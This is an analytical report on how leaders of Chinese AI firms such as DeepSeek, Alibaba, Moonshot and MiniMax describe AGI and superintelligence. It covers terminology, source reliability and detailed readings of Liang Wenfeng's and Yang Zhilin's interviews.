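# What Chinese AI company leaders say about AGI and superintelligence

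## The companies, their leaders and the words they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the mental work humans can do. There is no agreed test for it, and the companies pursuing it define it differently. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, made it a founding purpose. Since 2023 the heads of several Chinese AI companies have named the same goal in interviews, conference speeches and, in one case, a leaked meeting with investors. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has gone further and named superintelligence as the ultimate goal.

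DeepSeek, Zhipu (which also uses the name Z.ai), Moonshot AI, MiniMax and StepFun are startups that exist to build AI models. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are platform firms that can pay for AI research with the money they make from online shopping, short video and messaging. The startups need outside investors, which affects whom their founders have to persuade. Zhipu and MiniMax sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (China Daily, 2026) reports that both are now preparing to list on the mainland as well. DeepSeek relied on its founder's hedge fund for money until 2026, when it raised $7 billion in its first outside round (Fortune, 2026).

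| Speaker | Role | Company | Kind of company | Main occasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng (梁文锋) | Founder and chief executive | DeepSeek | Startup | Two long interviews, 2023 and 2024 |
| Eddie Wu (吴泳铭) | Chief executive | Alibaba | Platform firm | Keynote at Alibaba's cloud conference, September 2025 |
| Tang Jie (唐杰) | Founder and chief scientist | Zhipu | Startup, listed | Talk at the AGI-Next summit, January 2026 |
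| Zhang Peng (张鹏) | Chief executive | Zhipu | Startup, listed | Interview shortly before the company's listing |
| Yang Zhilin (杨植麟) | Founder and chief executive | Moonshot AI | Startup | Talk at the AGI-Next summit, January 2026 |
| Yan Junjie (闫俊杰) | Founder and chief executive | MiniMax | Startup, listed | Keynote at the World AI Conference, July 2025 |
| Jiang Daxin (姜大昕) | Founder and chief executive | StepFun | Startup | Launch of the company's models, 2024 |
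| Wu Yonghui (吴永辉) | Head of research at Seed, the AI model team | ByteDance | Platform firm | Long-term research programme, 2025 |
| Yao Shunyu (姚顺雨) | Chief AI scientist | Tencent | Platform firm | AGI-Next panel, January 2026 |

Some of these people cannot commit their companies to anything. Eddie Wu controls Alibaba's budget, but Yao came to Tencent from OpenAI as a researcher. The Chinese news site Huanqiu reports that Yao said in June 2026 that the task was to build a long-term organisation "based on AGI" in China. He was describing an ambition for one part of a very large firm. Liang seldom speaks publicly. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, singles out his two interviews with the Chinese outlet Dark Undercurrent among his few public statements.

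### The basic terms

ChinaTalk's *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled* (2025) covers a keynote in which Wu defined AGI as a system with human-level general cognitive abilities. OpenAI defines it in economic terms, as autonomous systems that surpass humans in most economically valuable tasks, according to the profile *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. A system that took over most paid office work but was slower than a child at picking up an unfamiliar game could meet OpenAI's definition but arguably not Wu's. Song-Chun Zhu, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, requires the system to handle an unlimited range of tasks, notice for itself what needs doing, and decide on the basis of values instead of being driven passively by data, according to Yuan's *Song-Chun Zhu* (2025).

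Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* observes that Chinese firms often have no shared definition of AGI even internally, so a public remark about it is frequently one person's opinion. That is a reason to attribute each definition to the speaker rather than the firm.

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that surpasses humans across the board, and Wu uses the term in this strong sense. He expects AGI to free people from 80% of routine work and ASI to produce "super scientists" and "super engineers", according to the summary in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025). At AGI-Next, a summit that Zhipu hosted with Tsinghua University, Tang Jie said that a computer's storage, programming and search together might yield "so-called" superintelligence, perhaps exceeding humans in certain areas, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). This is a far weaker claim than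 Wu's, although the English word is the same, because a chess program already exceeds humans in one area.

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round. Continual learning is a model's ability to keep learning after training, as a new employee does on the job. People confuse the two. In the translated questions and answers from Liang's investor meeting published by The Low Down (2026), one investor says that continual learning is what foreigners call recursive improvement. But a model could spend years learning the habits of an accounts department without contributing to AI research, and a model that learns nothing after its release could still write the code for its successor. In his answer to the investor, Liang connects the two as cause and effect, with continual learning speeding up the research.

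The Chinese term for recursive self-improvement is 递归自我改进, but company leaders can discuss the idea without using the term. Qian (2026), in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, points out that MiniMax didn't use it when the company said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its newly committed code.

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks with many steps, instead of only answering questions. Its abilities depend on the tools it can use. In a talk that the Sinica Podcast translated, Yao said that an agent with no food-delivery tool cannot order food, however clever its model is. This point suits a company like Tencent, which owns many such tools. Chinese usage is not settled here either, and DigiChina's *Lexicon* finds several terms for agentic AI in use.

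Compute is the processing power available for training and running models. The supply of advanced chips limits China's compute, partly because of American export controls. Lin Junyang, speaking at AGI-Next as technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that the United States had perhaps ten to a hundred times as much compute as China.

Releasing a model with open weights means publishing its parameters, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can run or adapt it. Chinese executives usually call this "open source" (开源), although a company can publish the weights while keeping its training data and much of its method private. Once outsiders have copies, the company cannot take the model back if it turns out to be dangerous.

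### One Chinese phrase, two English ones

The usual Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能. The first two characters mean "general" or "for general use", and the last four mean "artificial intelligence". The phrase could describe either an intelligence as general as a person's or software with many uses.

The translation of 通用人工智能 changes the meaning of a sentence from an April 2023 meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body. Heide quotes the Chinese in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*. The sentence opens 要重视通用人工智能发展, which can be translated as "Attach importance to developing artificial general intelligence" or "Attach importance to developing general-purpose AI", and ends with a call to guard against risks. If the first translation is right, China's leaders are endorsing the pursuit of a machine with the range of a human mind, and the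 risks could include losing control of it. If the second is right, they want more systems like ChatGPT, and the risks are more likely to be false information and leaked data.

Specialists disagree about which reading is normal. The translator of Yuan's article chose "general purpose", reasoning that Chinese writers usually mean broadly capable AI, not AI that resembles human cognition. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, analysts at the Georgetown University centre that published the translation, told Kuo that their team has read thousands of Chinese documents on AI and finds the Chinese and English terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. They also point out that Pei Wang, a colleague of the researcher who popularised "AGI", proposed the Chinese phrase for the same concept.

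The argument from the term's origin is weaker than it looks, because words change meaning once officials and marketing departments adopt them. The brackets are better evidence, but only for the documents that have them. Chan (2026) takes a position in between in *Does China care about AGI?*, that the term mostly means general-purpose AI in official texts and AGI when company founders use it. This fits the executives well. Liang removed any doubt about his meaning by using the English letters in a Chinese sentence in 2024, 我们目的地是AGI ("our destination is AGI"), and Wu did so by spelling out a definition.

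Corporate prose needs more careful reading. In English, MiniMax says it is "building toward artificial general intelligence" and, in the next sentence, that it develops "general-purpose foundation models". So it distinguishes its goal from its current product, at least in English. But the World Economic Forum's *MiniMax* page credits the company with "leading universal artificial intelligence engine technology". "Universal" looks like a third translation of 通用, after "general" and "general-purpose", and AGI would make no sense there because the page describes technology the company already had. When a Chinese executive uses the Chinese phrase without adding "AGI" or a definition, it is safest to leave its meaning open.

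### What different kinds of statement are worth

The statements reach the public in five forms, listed here from the strongest to the weakest evidence of what a company is willing to stand behind: prospectuses, prepared keynotes, edited interviews, panel remarks and leaked transcripts.

A prospectus is the legally binding document in which a company describes its business and risks to investors and regulators before selling shares. The company has reason to describe a large market, and its lawyers have reason to list every danger they can think of, because a disclosed risk is harder to sue over. A warning about AI in a prospectus therefore shows that the company knows of the danger, but is little evidence of whether the chief executive worries about it. Ordinary investor pages carry less legal weight. MiniMax's *Company Profile* mentions advancing AI "towards AGI" in the same paragraph that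 advertises its video and music models.

Keynotes are scripted, so the wording is deliberate. The audience is customers, partners, the press and often officials. Wu was speaking at the annual conference of Alibaba's cloud business, and in the same speech he forecast more than $4 trillion of worldwide AI investment over five years. Because Alibaba sells computing, a prediction of superintelligence is also a prediction of demand for its products, though that doesn't prove Wu doubts it. Yan's speech at the government-backed World AI Conference was titled "Everyone's AI" (MiniMax, 2025), and an emphasis on shared benefit suits that event.

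Journalists choose what to ask in an interview, and editors decide which answers to publish. A founder may most want to reach engineers. Liang has said that the world's hardest problems are what attract the best talent, so AGI is a recruiting pitch as well as a goal. Zhang Peng told a podcast that Zhipu's founders wanted to explore what AGI is and had not set out simply to make money. The timing of a statement also matters. Qian concedes that a sceptic could dismiss Zhang's account of the route to AGI as hype because he gave it in an interview just before Zhipu went public.

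Song-Chun Zhu says most company people who talk about AGI are entrepreneurs using the term to raise funds and attract attention. Zhu is hardly neutral, since he runs an institute with a competing theory of how to reach AGI. Qian answers that founders, academics and state-linked scientists have arrived at similar technical views, which would be odd if the talk were only salesmanship. The similarity could also come from people reading one another's work, but it still counts against the idea that all the talk of AGI is a way to raise money.

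Leaders speak more loosely at summits, where they address peers and students, answer what they are asked, and have reason to sound technically serious. The English record can also be incomplete. ChinaTalk cut a 40-page Chinese transcript of AGI-Next by half and only summarised Yang Zhilin's talk. According to that summary, Yang quoted a conversation with Kimi, Moonshot's chatbot: giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation, and fear must not halt progress. This is one of the few remarks from the event about slowing down, and it opposes the idea. But the words are partly a chatbot's, and readers of the summary cannot tell what Yang said before and after them. A speaker who never mentions risk in an abridged text may have done so in a passage the editor cut.

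The leaked transcript of Liang's investor meeting of May 2026 comes last because nobody has authenticated it. The Chinese text, *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文* ("Full record of Liang Wenfeng's four-hour investor session"), opens with a notice that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. Bloomberg, whose report Fortune carried, had not verified it either. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that DeepSeek suspended a later funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of what he had said. This is circumstantial evidence that the text is based on a real meeting, though a garbled account could have frustrated him just as much.

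The order might well be reversed for candour. The host of the meeting asked investors not to record it or pass on sensitive details, so Liang had less reason to tailor his words to officials or rivals. But he was speaking to investors, which gave him a reason to make AGI sound both achievable and profitable.

### Two meanings of restraint

The English word "restraint" and the Chinese 克制 can both refer to commercial or safety decisions. Commercial restraint means forgoing profit, users or product lines, while safety restraint means delaying, limiting or withholding a model because of the harm it might do. A remark about prices can therefore be mistaken for a remark about danger.

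Liang repeatedly uses the word 克制 (restraint) in the leaked text, and he says he means it as a commercial consideration. DeepSeek charges less than its customers would pay and doesn't fight for users, because he thinks a company that grabs less is more likely to succeed. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* notes that the dangers of AGI never come up in the four hours. A headline reporting that DeepSeek's founder calls for restraint on the way to AGI would therefore be accurate, but almost all readers would wrongly assume he was talking about those dangers.

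The two kinds of restraint can conflict. Liang counts open source as part of his restraint, since it means sharing gains that DeepSeek might have kept. Someone worried about misuse could ask the company to show restraint by keeping the same weights private. The word "pause" can be misread in the same way. In July 2026 DeepSeek paused the signing of investment agreements, and the reports do not mention any halt to training.

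A company shows safety restraint only when it decides against something it could have done because it wants to avoid a harm. Training a smaller model than it would like because it cannot buy enough chips does not count, though this can also look like restraint.

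## Liang Wenfeng's interviews of 2023 and 2024

Liang Wenfeng gave both of his long interviews to Yu Lili, a reporter for Waves (暗涌, sometimes translated as Dark Undercurrent). The first came out in May 2023, a month after his hedge fund, High-Flyer, announced that it was going into AI. The second came out in July 2024, two months after a cheap DeepSeek model started a price war among Chinese AI companies.

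Liang was not yet a celebrity when he gave these interviews. People in China's AI community rarely mentioned DeepSeek before December 2024, according to Schneider, Zhang and colleagues' *DeepSeek* (2025). Yu was a friendly interviewer who called him a technological idealist in her introduction to the second interview, but she repeatedly pressed him about money.

### The 2023 interview

High-Flyer is a fund that uses computer models to decide what to buy and sell. In April 2023, it said it would set up an independent group to explore the essence of AGI. Its managing director, Lu Zhengzhe, had to insist that the fund would not use AGI to trade stocks, Xu reported in *Chinese Quant Hedge Fund High-Flyer Won't Use AGI to Trade Stocks* (2023). The fund already owned about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. According to Yu's *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), that was commonly thought to be the minimum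 for training a large model from scratch.

Liang told Yu that AGI was probably one of the hardest things left to attempt, so for his team the question was how to do it, not why. He followed the Chinese phrase immediately with 也就是AGI ("that is, AGI"), so he was as explicit in 2023 as he was in 2024. He gave no test for having reached AGI. He came closest to defining it with the phrase "human-like" AI, and Yu adds in the introduction that the new company wanted to build AI of a truly human level.

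Liang said he started with language models because human thought may be a process of weaving language in the head. If so, human-like intelligence could emerge from a model trained on language. He presented this as a hypothesis to test, and planned to add vision later.

Liang distinguished replication from research. A company that only wanted to reproduce GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could work from public papers and code and would need few training runs. Research needs many experiments and comparisons, and therefore more compute and better people. Yu's article puts the cost of getting started at $50 million and of a single training run at upwards of $10 million. (The English translation has yuan instead of dollars, which makes the sums look about seven times smaller.)

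When Yu called this crazy for a commercial company, Liang agreed that there was probably no commercial reason for it, because basic research earns little for what it costs. Few chief executives would say that to a reporter, but Liang could because he was mostly spending his own fund's money. Yu also raised the suspicion that High-Flyer was talking about AI to boost its other business, and Liang replied that the fund had largely stopped raising outside money.

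### From AGI to new architectures

By July 2024 DeepSeek had released V2, an open-weights model that cost 1 yuan per million tokens (words or parts of words) to run, about a seventieth of the cost of GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their prices in response. Liang said he hadn't meant to start a price war and that DeepSeek had just priced the model slightly above cost.

Most Chinese companies were then copying the structure of Llama, Meta's open-weights model. In the second interview, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates, Yu asked why DeepSeek had designed its own. Liang's answer has four steps:

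1. A company that only wants to make applications can sensibly copy Llama and get its product out quickly, but DeepSeek's destination is AGI.
2. AGI requires much stronger models, and DeepSeek's resources for building them are limited.
3. DeepSeek therefore has to find model structures that produce more capability from the same resources.
4. That research comes before applications.

The fourth step doesn't follow from the others alone, because a company could both do the research and sell applications. Liang supported it with his view that AI was in a period of rapid technical innovation and that the boom in applications had not yet come. He said other companies could build products on DeepSeek's models, but that DeepSeek could also make its own if it needed to.

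V2 shows what he meant by a new structure. Its designers changed attention, the part of a model that relates each word to the words before it, so that it used 5 to 13% of the memory of the usual method. They also divided the network into "experts" and activated only some of them for each token, which saves computation. Liang described this kind of work as part of scaling up to larger models rather than an alternative to it. He remained optimistic when Yu said many people had begun to doubt the scaling law.

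According to ChinaTalk, the analyst Dylan Patel guessed that DeepSeek had access to more than 50,000 of Nvidia's newer Hopper chips, which would provide far more computing power than the 10,000 A100s it admitted to. If Patel was right, DeepSeek had a lot of compute by Chinese standards. Efficiency would still matter, since a method that halves the cost of training is worth more to a company with more chips. But Liang's argument shows only that a company short of chips needs better architectures to keep scaling, not that those architectures will lead to AGI.

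Liang said AGI might take two, five or ten years but would come in our lifetimes, and that even inside DeepSeek there was no agreed roadmap. The company had bet on three directions: mathematics and code, multimodality (handling images and sound as well as text), and natural language. Mathematics and code resemble the game of Go because a program can check its own answers, and so might teach itself to a high level. Multimodality and learning in the real human world might also be necessary. His 2023 conjecture about language had thus become one possibility among several. By 2026 his roadmap centred on learning itself.

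### The fourfold estimate

Liang estimated that China's best models might be half as efficient as the best foreign ones in structure and "training dynamics", meaning how well the training process turns computation into ability. That alone would double the compute needed for the same result. Chinese developers might also get half as much out of their data, so they would need twice as much data and the compute to process it. He estimated that they would need four times the compute in total.

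The two gaps multiply because the total compute is roughly the compute spent on each unit of data times the amount of data. If the best foreign laboratory spends *c* on each unit and uses *D* units, its total is *cD*. A Chinese laboratory with both disadvantages spends 2*c* on each of 2*D* units:

2*c* × 2*D* = 4*cD*

The two gaps multiply, so twofold gaps in structure and data require four times the compute. A threefold gap in structure and a twofold gap in data would require six times as much.

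By these figures, a Chinese laboratory with 10,000 chips gets the results that the best foreign laboratory could get with 2,500. Closing either gap completely would raise the equivalent to 5,000. Export controls are a separate handicap. A Chinese laboratory that also had only a quarter as many chips as its rival would have a sixteenth of the rival's effective compute.

Liang said "might" about both gaps and gave no measurements, so the estimate is an informed guess by someone who trained such models. He also treated the gaps as independent. A model with a better structure may learn more from each piece of data. If so, he counted part of the disadvantage twice, and the true figure is below four. Still, the estimate explains why he wouldn't copy Llama. He believed its structure was two generations behind the foreign frontier in efficiency, so a company that adopted it would start with the same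 disadvantage.

DeepSeek's published work supports what Liang said about priorities. Mohanty's *The DeepSeek Series* (2025) reviews the company's papers and finds that their main themes include cost and memory efficiency, as well as training large models on limited hardware.

### Open publication and outside money

In 2023 Liang said he wanted even a small app to be able to use large models cheaply, and didn't want a few people and companies to monopolize the technology. In 2024 Yu raised the objection that competitors would copy whatever DeepSeek published. Liang replied that secrecy gives only temporary protection when a technology is changing fast, and that even OpenAI's decision to keep its models closed couldn't stop others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's protection was a team that had learned how to innovate. In his view, the company lost nothing by publishing, and openness helped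 it attract engineers, who are proud when others follow their work.

"Nothing" is too strong, because a competitor that can read how V2's attention works saves months of experiments. Liang's reasoning holds as long as DeepSeek keeps inventing faster than others copy, and he also said in the interview that replication takes time and money even without secrets.

In 2023 Liang had not yet ruled out outside money and was talking to possible funders. Yu put the cost of entering the field at $200–300 million. Liang found that venture capitalists were wary of a company that put research first, because they need to sell their stakes eventually and want products soon. High-Flyer had a research budget, and he suggested that some of the several hundred million yuan it gave to charity each year could go to DeepSeek if necessary.

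In 2024 he presented the same position as a choice. He said DeepSeek had no plans to raise money "in the short term", and that its problem had always been the ban on shipments of advanced chips, not money. He argued that more investment doesn't necessarily produce more innovation, or the big companies would already have all the innovation. DeepSeek kept to its position on fundraising until 2026.

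### Originality and imitation

Liang told Yu that the real gap between Chinese and American AI was the difference between originality and imitation, not the year or two that people often cited. A follower can shorten that delay by working faster, but it still has to wait for someone else to have the next idea.

For thirty years, Liang said, Chinese companies had made money by applying technology that others invented. They treated Moore's law, the regular improvement of computer chips, as something that fell from the sky every 18 months, and they were now treating the scaling law the same way. But generations of engineers in a Western-led technical community had worked to produce these improvements. He said China was now rich enough to contribute instead of free-riding, but it lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people. He also argued that many Chinese chips had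 failed to develop because their makers had only second-hand information about where the technology was going, so somebody in China had to work at the frontier.

Liang also made a separate commercial argument that would apply in any country. He said America's most profitable companies are technology firms that spent a long time building up their knowledge before they profited from it. Big firms have users and cash, but the businesses that bring in the cash also burden them and leave them open to disruption. He expected specialised companies to provide the basic models and others to build on top of them. He gave the same answer to sceptical investors such as Zhu Xiaohu of GSR Ventures, whose approach he called consistent but better suited to companies that want to make money quickly.

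Neither the national argument nor the commercial one depends on AGI. Original Chinese work on chips or medicines would satisfy the first, and many kinds of patient research could satisfy the second. Liang's reasons for pursuing AGI in particular are curiosity and the wish to work on the hardest problem available, as they were in 2023. He hardly made the national argument in that first interview. His thinking may have changed by 2024, or Yu's questions may have prompted the argument, since many of them that year were about how Chinese companies compare with American ones.

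Liang wanted Chinese companies to join a global technical community as contributors, and he didn't describe AI development as a race that China had to win. He was giving DeepSeek's methods away to the people he hoped to catch up with.

### Hiring and organisation

Liang believed that this kind of research needs people who don't yet know how things are usually done. He said in 2023 that someone with experience will say at once how to do a task, while someone without it has to work out what suits the present situation. His example was High-Flyer's two main salespeople, one of whom had worked in the German machinery trade while the other had written code for a brokerage. They achieved nothing in their first year, but the fund set no sales targets and waited for them to succeed.

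DeepSeek hired in the same way. Liang said that the V2 team consisted of new graduates from top universities, doctoral students on internships and people a few years out of university, and that none had returned from overseas. He does not mention adding literary people to his engineering teams in either interview, although Burleigh (2025), in *DeepSeek's CEO came out of nowhere to challenge Jensen Huang*, writes that he has been open about doing so. The remark she quotes in support, that everyone brings their own ideas, comes from an answer about how DeepSeek divides up its work.

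According to Liang, anyone at DeepSeek could use the training cluster without approval and recruit any colleague who was interested. When an idea looked promising, management gave it more resources. V2's attention mechanism began this way. A young researcher who had been studying how earlier designs evolved thought of an alternative, and DeepSeek formed a team that took several months to make it work. This is a single success, described by the founder, and he didn't say how many ideas had used computing time and failed, though he had acknowledged to Yu in 2023 that innovation is expensive, inefficient and sometimes wasteful.

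### What the interviews leave out

Introducing its translation, ChinaTalk says that DeepSeek's mission statement is only about unravelling the mystery of AGI with curiosity and, unlike earlier versions of the same ambition, does not mention safety, competition or the stakes for humanity. In the profile it posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, DeepSeek similarly calls itself "dedicated to making AGI a reality" and promises curiosity and "long-termism". Here the term probably means patience, as it usually does in Chinese business writing, rather than the ethical view of that name.

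In its April 2023 announcement, quoted by Baptista for Reuters, High-Flyer promised to devote itself to AI technology "that benefits all of humanity", but the promise contained no warning.

Liang wasn't asked about AI safety, misuse or loss of control in either interview, and he didn't raise them. His closest remark in 2023 was about monopoly, which concerns who owns the technology rather than what it might do. In 2024 he said that even the chance to drive a taxi might be gone, but he was explaining why parents in his home province had come to value education, and he didn't name AI as the cause. He mentioned no money or staff for safety, and no circumstances in which DeepSeek would slow down or withhold a model. When he said that DeepSeek would not go closed-source, he made no exception for dangerous models.

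Yu never asked Liang about any of this, so his silence is weaker evidence than a dismissive answer would have been. But he had chances to raise it. He thought AGI might be only two years away, and when she asked what the end state of large models would look like, he talked about specialised companies and the division of labour.

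## What the founders of Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun said they were building

Liang could start DeepSeek with his hedge fund's chips and money, but Yang Zhilin had to find investors first. Yang was in the United States in the weeks after ChatGPT came out, and he calculated there that a company aiming at AGI would need at least $100 million within a few months. He told few people the figure because he expected them to think it impossible. He founded Moonshot AI in March 2023 and told this story a year later to Zhang Xiaojun of Tencent News. *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO Yang Zhilin* translates their conversation, an interview with the outlet Overseas Unicorn, and a question-and-answer session with reporters, all from 2024.

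### Yang Zhilin and the dark side of the moon

Yang studied at Tsinghua University under Tang Jie, who later co-founded Zhipu, and took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, according to Caixin Global's *In Profile* (2026). Moonshot's Chinese name, 月之暗面, means "dark side of the moon" and comes from the Pink Floyd album. On a podcast summarised in AI Proem's *Moonshot AI's Founder*, Yang said that people usually see only the lit side of the moon, and that AGI is mysterious like the dark side. He said the English name stands for something ambitious and difficult, like landing on the moon.

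One name implies a goal with a clear end, a moon landing, while the other implies an exploration of the unknown that may never finish. Yang has described Moonshot's work in both ways. In February 2024 he said, figuratively, that the company had built a prototype rocket and was making test flights. In 2025 he compared the work to climbing a mountain that might have no summit, and said he hoped it had none.

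When Zhang Xiaojun asked whether he wanted to create the "Chinese OpenAI", Yang said he didn't want to make "China's" anything. He thought an AGI company could not survive for long inside a protected home market. He wanted to combine OpenAI's technological idealism with ByteDance's approach to business.

### Scaling and the two cords

Yang told Overseas Unicorn that the scaling law was the only thing that had really worked in 70 or 80 years of AI research. He told Zhang Xiaojun that the probability it would eventually fail was about zero. As an intern at Google, he had learned to ask whether a method was general enough to cover every problem and whether it kept improving with more compute. BERT, a popular language model in 2019, failed the first test because no amount of scaling would have let it write an article. Yang dismissed small improvements to methods that fail these tests as "woodcarving"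 (雕花).

ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*, a second translation of the Overseas Unicorn interview, sets out his picture of AGI in three layers:

1. At the bottom is a model trained at scale to predict the next token. Every company has this layer.
2. In the middle are two unsolved problems: representing everything, from a book to the three-dimensional world, in one form, and getting past the shortage of training data.
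3. At the top are abilities that users notice, such as handling long documents, planning over many steps and acting as an agent.

Yang explained the data problem by comparing an AI system to a box with a power cord and a data cord. The world's supply of good data is limited, so the next generation would have to unplug the data cord and produce intelligence from electricity alone. A model would do this by generating examples and training on them. He thought that by 2026 a company might use ten times as much computation to generate data as to train. He said such data was relatively easy to make for mathematics and code, but nobody had a complete solution for general problems.

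He expected this plan to take two to three years. He also predicted "some degree of AGI" within three years, meaning that AI could do many of the things people do today, perhaps better. This was the closest he came to defining AGI in 2024, and he did not say how to test for it.

Yang told Overseas Unicorn that once models no longer depended on human data, those of the GPT-6 generation and later should be able to evolve on their own and pass the limits of human ability. This is narrower than recursive self-improvement, because a model that writes its own training problems isn't necessarily designing its successor. Yang was answering a question about hiring, to argue that an AGI company could stay small. He didn't mention how people would keep control of a model that was improving without them.

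### Long context as memory

A model's context is the text it can take into account at one time. Moonshot's chatbot, Kimi, could handle a context of 200,000 Chinese characters when it launched in October 2023 and 2 million a few months later.

Yang argued that every advance in language models had really been an increase in context length. He put the effective length at about 5 words for word2vec, a method then ten years old, about 20 for the recurrent networks that followed, several thousand for transformers, and hundreds of thousands by early 2024. He said a context of a billion tokens would solve the problems of the time.

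He expected the growth to be exponential, so his figures imply a date. Going from 5 to 200,000 in ten years is a 40,000-fold increase, or about 15 doublings. A billion is another 5,000 times as much, or about 12 more doublings, which would take eight years at the same speed. On this trend the billion-token model would arrive around 2032, well after his date for "some degree of AGI". (The calculation treats words, characters and tokens as equal, so it is only rough.)

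Yang thought of a large model as a new kind of computer, with the context as its memory, where users could eventually put everything on their hard drives. He also thought long context would replace fine-tuning (training a model further for a particular purpose), because the model could read its whole history with a user and adapt to it.

A model that can take in a long text may still be unable to solve a problem using it, and Yang partly accepted this. He said that a long context window was of little use unless the model could also reason over its contents, follow instructions and recall details accurately. By November 2024 he had shifted his emphasis to reasoning, telling reporters that it set the upper limit of what AI could do.

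### Users as a source of money and data

Liang was content for other companies to build products on DeepSeek's models, but Yang told Overseas Unicorn that AGI and products were both goals in themselves. He said a company that cared too little about its users might never reach AGI, because progress then came from scaling up models but would eventually come from scaling up user data. Moonshot therefore chose consumers over business customers from the beginning.

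He estimated that AGI would require tens of billions of dollars, and wanted a business that could generate this money as it grew. It might charge for each completed task, as an outsourcing firm does. He also expected to sell advertising, which he thought could be far more efficient in personal conversations. In the same interview, he said users should come to regard the AI as a friend they could tell anything. These two plans are hard to combine, because people might confide less in an AI that used what they said to choose advertisements.

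Kimi had 36 million monthly users by November 2024, and Yang said Moonshot's most important task was keeping them. He had also dropped other products, because running three businesses at once would have made Moonshot resemble a big technology company without any advantage over one. He explained this as a way to protect innovation.

Caixin Global reports that DeepSeek's success in early 2025 turned investors' attention from user numbers back to model quality. Moonshot cut its advertising, abandoned a model called K1 and concentrated on the larger K2. Investors kept funding the research, and Moonshot's valuation rose from about $8 billion to $50 billion within roughly six months of 2026, as it prepared to list in Hong Kong. Yang owns about 51.8% of Moonshot's Chinese entity, so his statements about the company's direction carry more weight than a hired executive's would.

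### From thinking to acting

Yang made his remarks about reasoning at the launch of k0-math, a model trained to work through math problems. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different approaches and is rewarded for good results. It could combine several failed attempts into a correct solution. It also overthought easy questions. When asked for 1 + 1, it checked for a trick, tested the sum on apples and then on hours, and finally confirmed that the answer was 2.

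After releasing K2 in July 2025, Yang compared a model that only reasons to a brain in a tank, according to The AI Corner's *Yang Zhilin's Agent Playbook*. Such a model thinks for a long time but has no contact with the outside world, while an agent searches or runs code and uses the result to choose its next step. Yang thought the two abilities could develop separately, because he considered Anthropic's Claude a better agent than reasoner. He described coding as only the "fingertip" of a hand, because he wanted a general agent that also happened to be good at code.

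By March 2026 Yang Zhilin had a new plan with three parts: getting more out of each token of training data, long context, and "agent swarms", meaning many agents that work on a task together. He expected the gains from the three to multiply, according to *月之暗面Kimi杨植麟 GTC 2026 演讲* (Li, 2026), a report on his talk at Nvidia's developer conference. If each doubled what a model could do and the gains didn't overlap, the combined gain would be eightfold.

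The first part depends on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Most companies had used one called Adam since about 2014. Moonshot adopted another, Muon, which takes account of how parameters depend on each other. Yang said Muon let a model learn twice as much from the same data, so 30 trillion tokens would teach it as much as 60 trillion had before. When Moonshot first tried Muon on the trillion-parameter K2, some of the model's internal scores grew out of control and training became unstable.

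Zhang Yutong, Moonshot's president, made the same case for efficiency at Davos in January 2026 (transcript in Digital Watch, *China's AI+ Economy*, 2026). She said the company had matched the performance of leading models with 1% of the resources of comparable laboratories, because it had known from the start that it didn't have "the luxury to just scale up the compute". She didn't say whether those resources were chips, money or staff. If she meant chips, her figure matches the upper end of Lin Junyang's estimate of the American lead in compute.

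The moderator also asked Zhang Yutong what she thought of China's focus on spreading AI, given that the AI Plus programme, the official plan for doing so across the economy, doesn't mention AGI. She replied by citing the size of China's industries, the public's openness to new technology and the number of job applicants who now build personal websites with AI. She didn't mention AGI in her answer, although she is president of a company that Yang founded to reach it.

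### How Yang's wording changed

| Occasion | How he described the goal | How he expected to get there |
|---|---|---|
| Two interviews, February 2024 | "Some degree of AGI" within three years | Scaling, "lossless" long context, user data |
| Launch of k0-math, November 2024 | AGI, still at an early stage | Reasoning, reinforcement learning |
| Interview after K2, 2025 | AGI as a direction, with no single moment of arrival | Agents, more learning from the same data |
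| Two speeches, March 2026 | The upper limit of intelligence | Token efficiency, long context, agent swarms |

The three-year forecast was the first claim Yang dropped. By 2025 he was saying that nobody would reach AGI overnight. He reasoned that models were already beating almost everyone at some things, such as mathematics competitions, while the economy might take far longer to adjust. This is a reasonable view of uneven progress, but it sets no date by which his prediction could be tested.

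The super-app and the theory that user data would eventually matter more than the model also become less prominent. Agents, which were already in the top layer of his 2024 scheme, become much more important. Long context remains, but its purpose changes from mainly remembering the user in 2024 to completing long tasks by 2026.

At the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing on 25 March 2026, Yang repeated his power cord idea, saying that building large models is essentially turning more energy into intelligence. But Li (2026), in *2026中关村论坛|杨植麟*, reports that he also wanted to extract more intelligence from a limited stock of data. He was therefore still relying on the data cord two years after he gave himself two to three years to unplug it.

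Yang's public statements changed most clearly on open source and China. In February 2024 he said it would probably make no sense for a company with a leading model to publish it, though companies that were behind might do so. Moonshot then released K2 and K3 with open weights, and Yang titled his Zhongguancun Forum speech "Open-source AI: accelerating the exploration of the upper limit of intelligence". He had earlier not wanted to make the Chinese version of anything, but he told a reporter at the forum that Chinese firms were increasingly driving structural change in AI, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI founder talks about future plans as Musk praises work*. The forum is a showcase for Chinese technology, so the setting may explain some of the change.

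### What Yang said about danger

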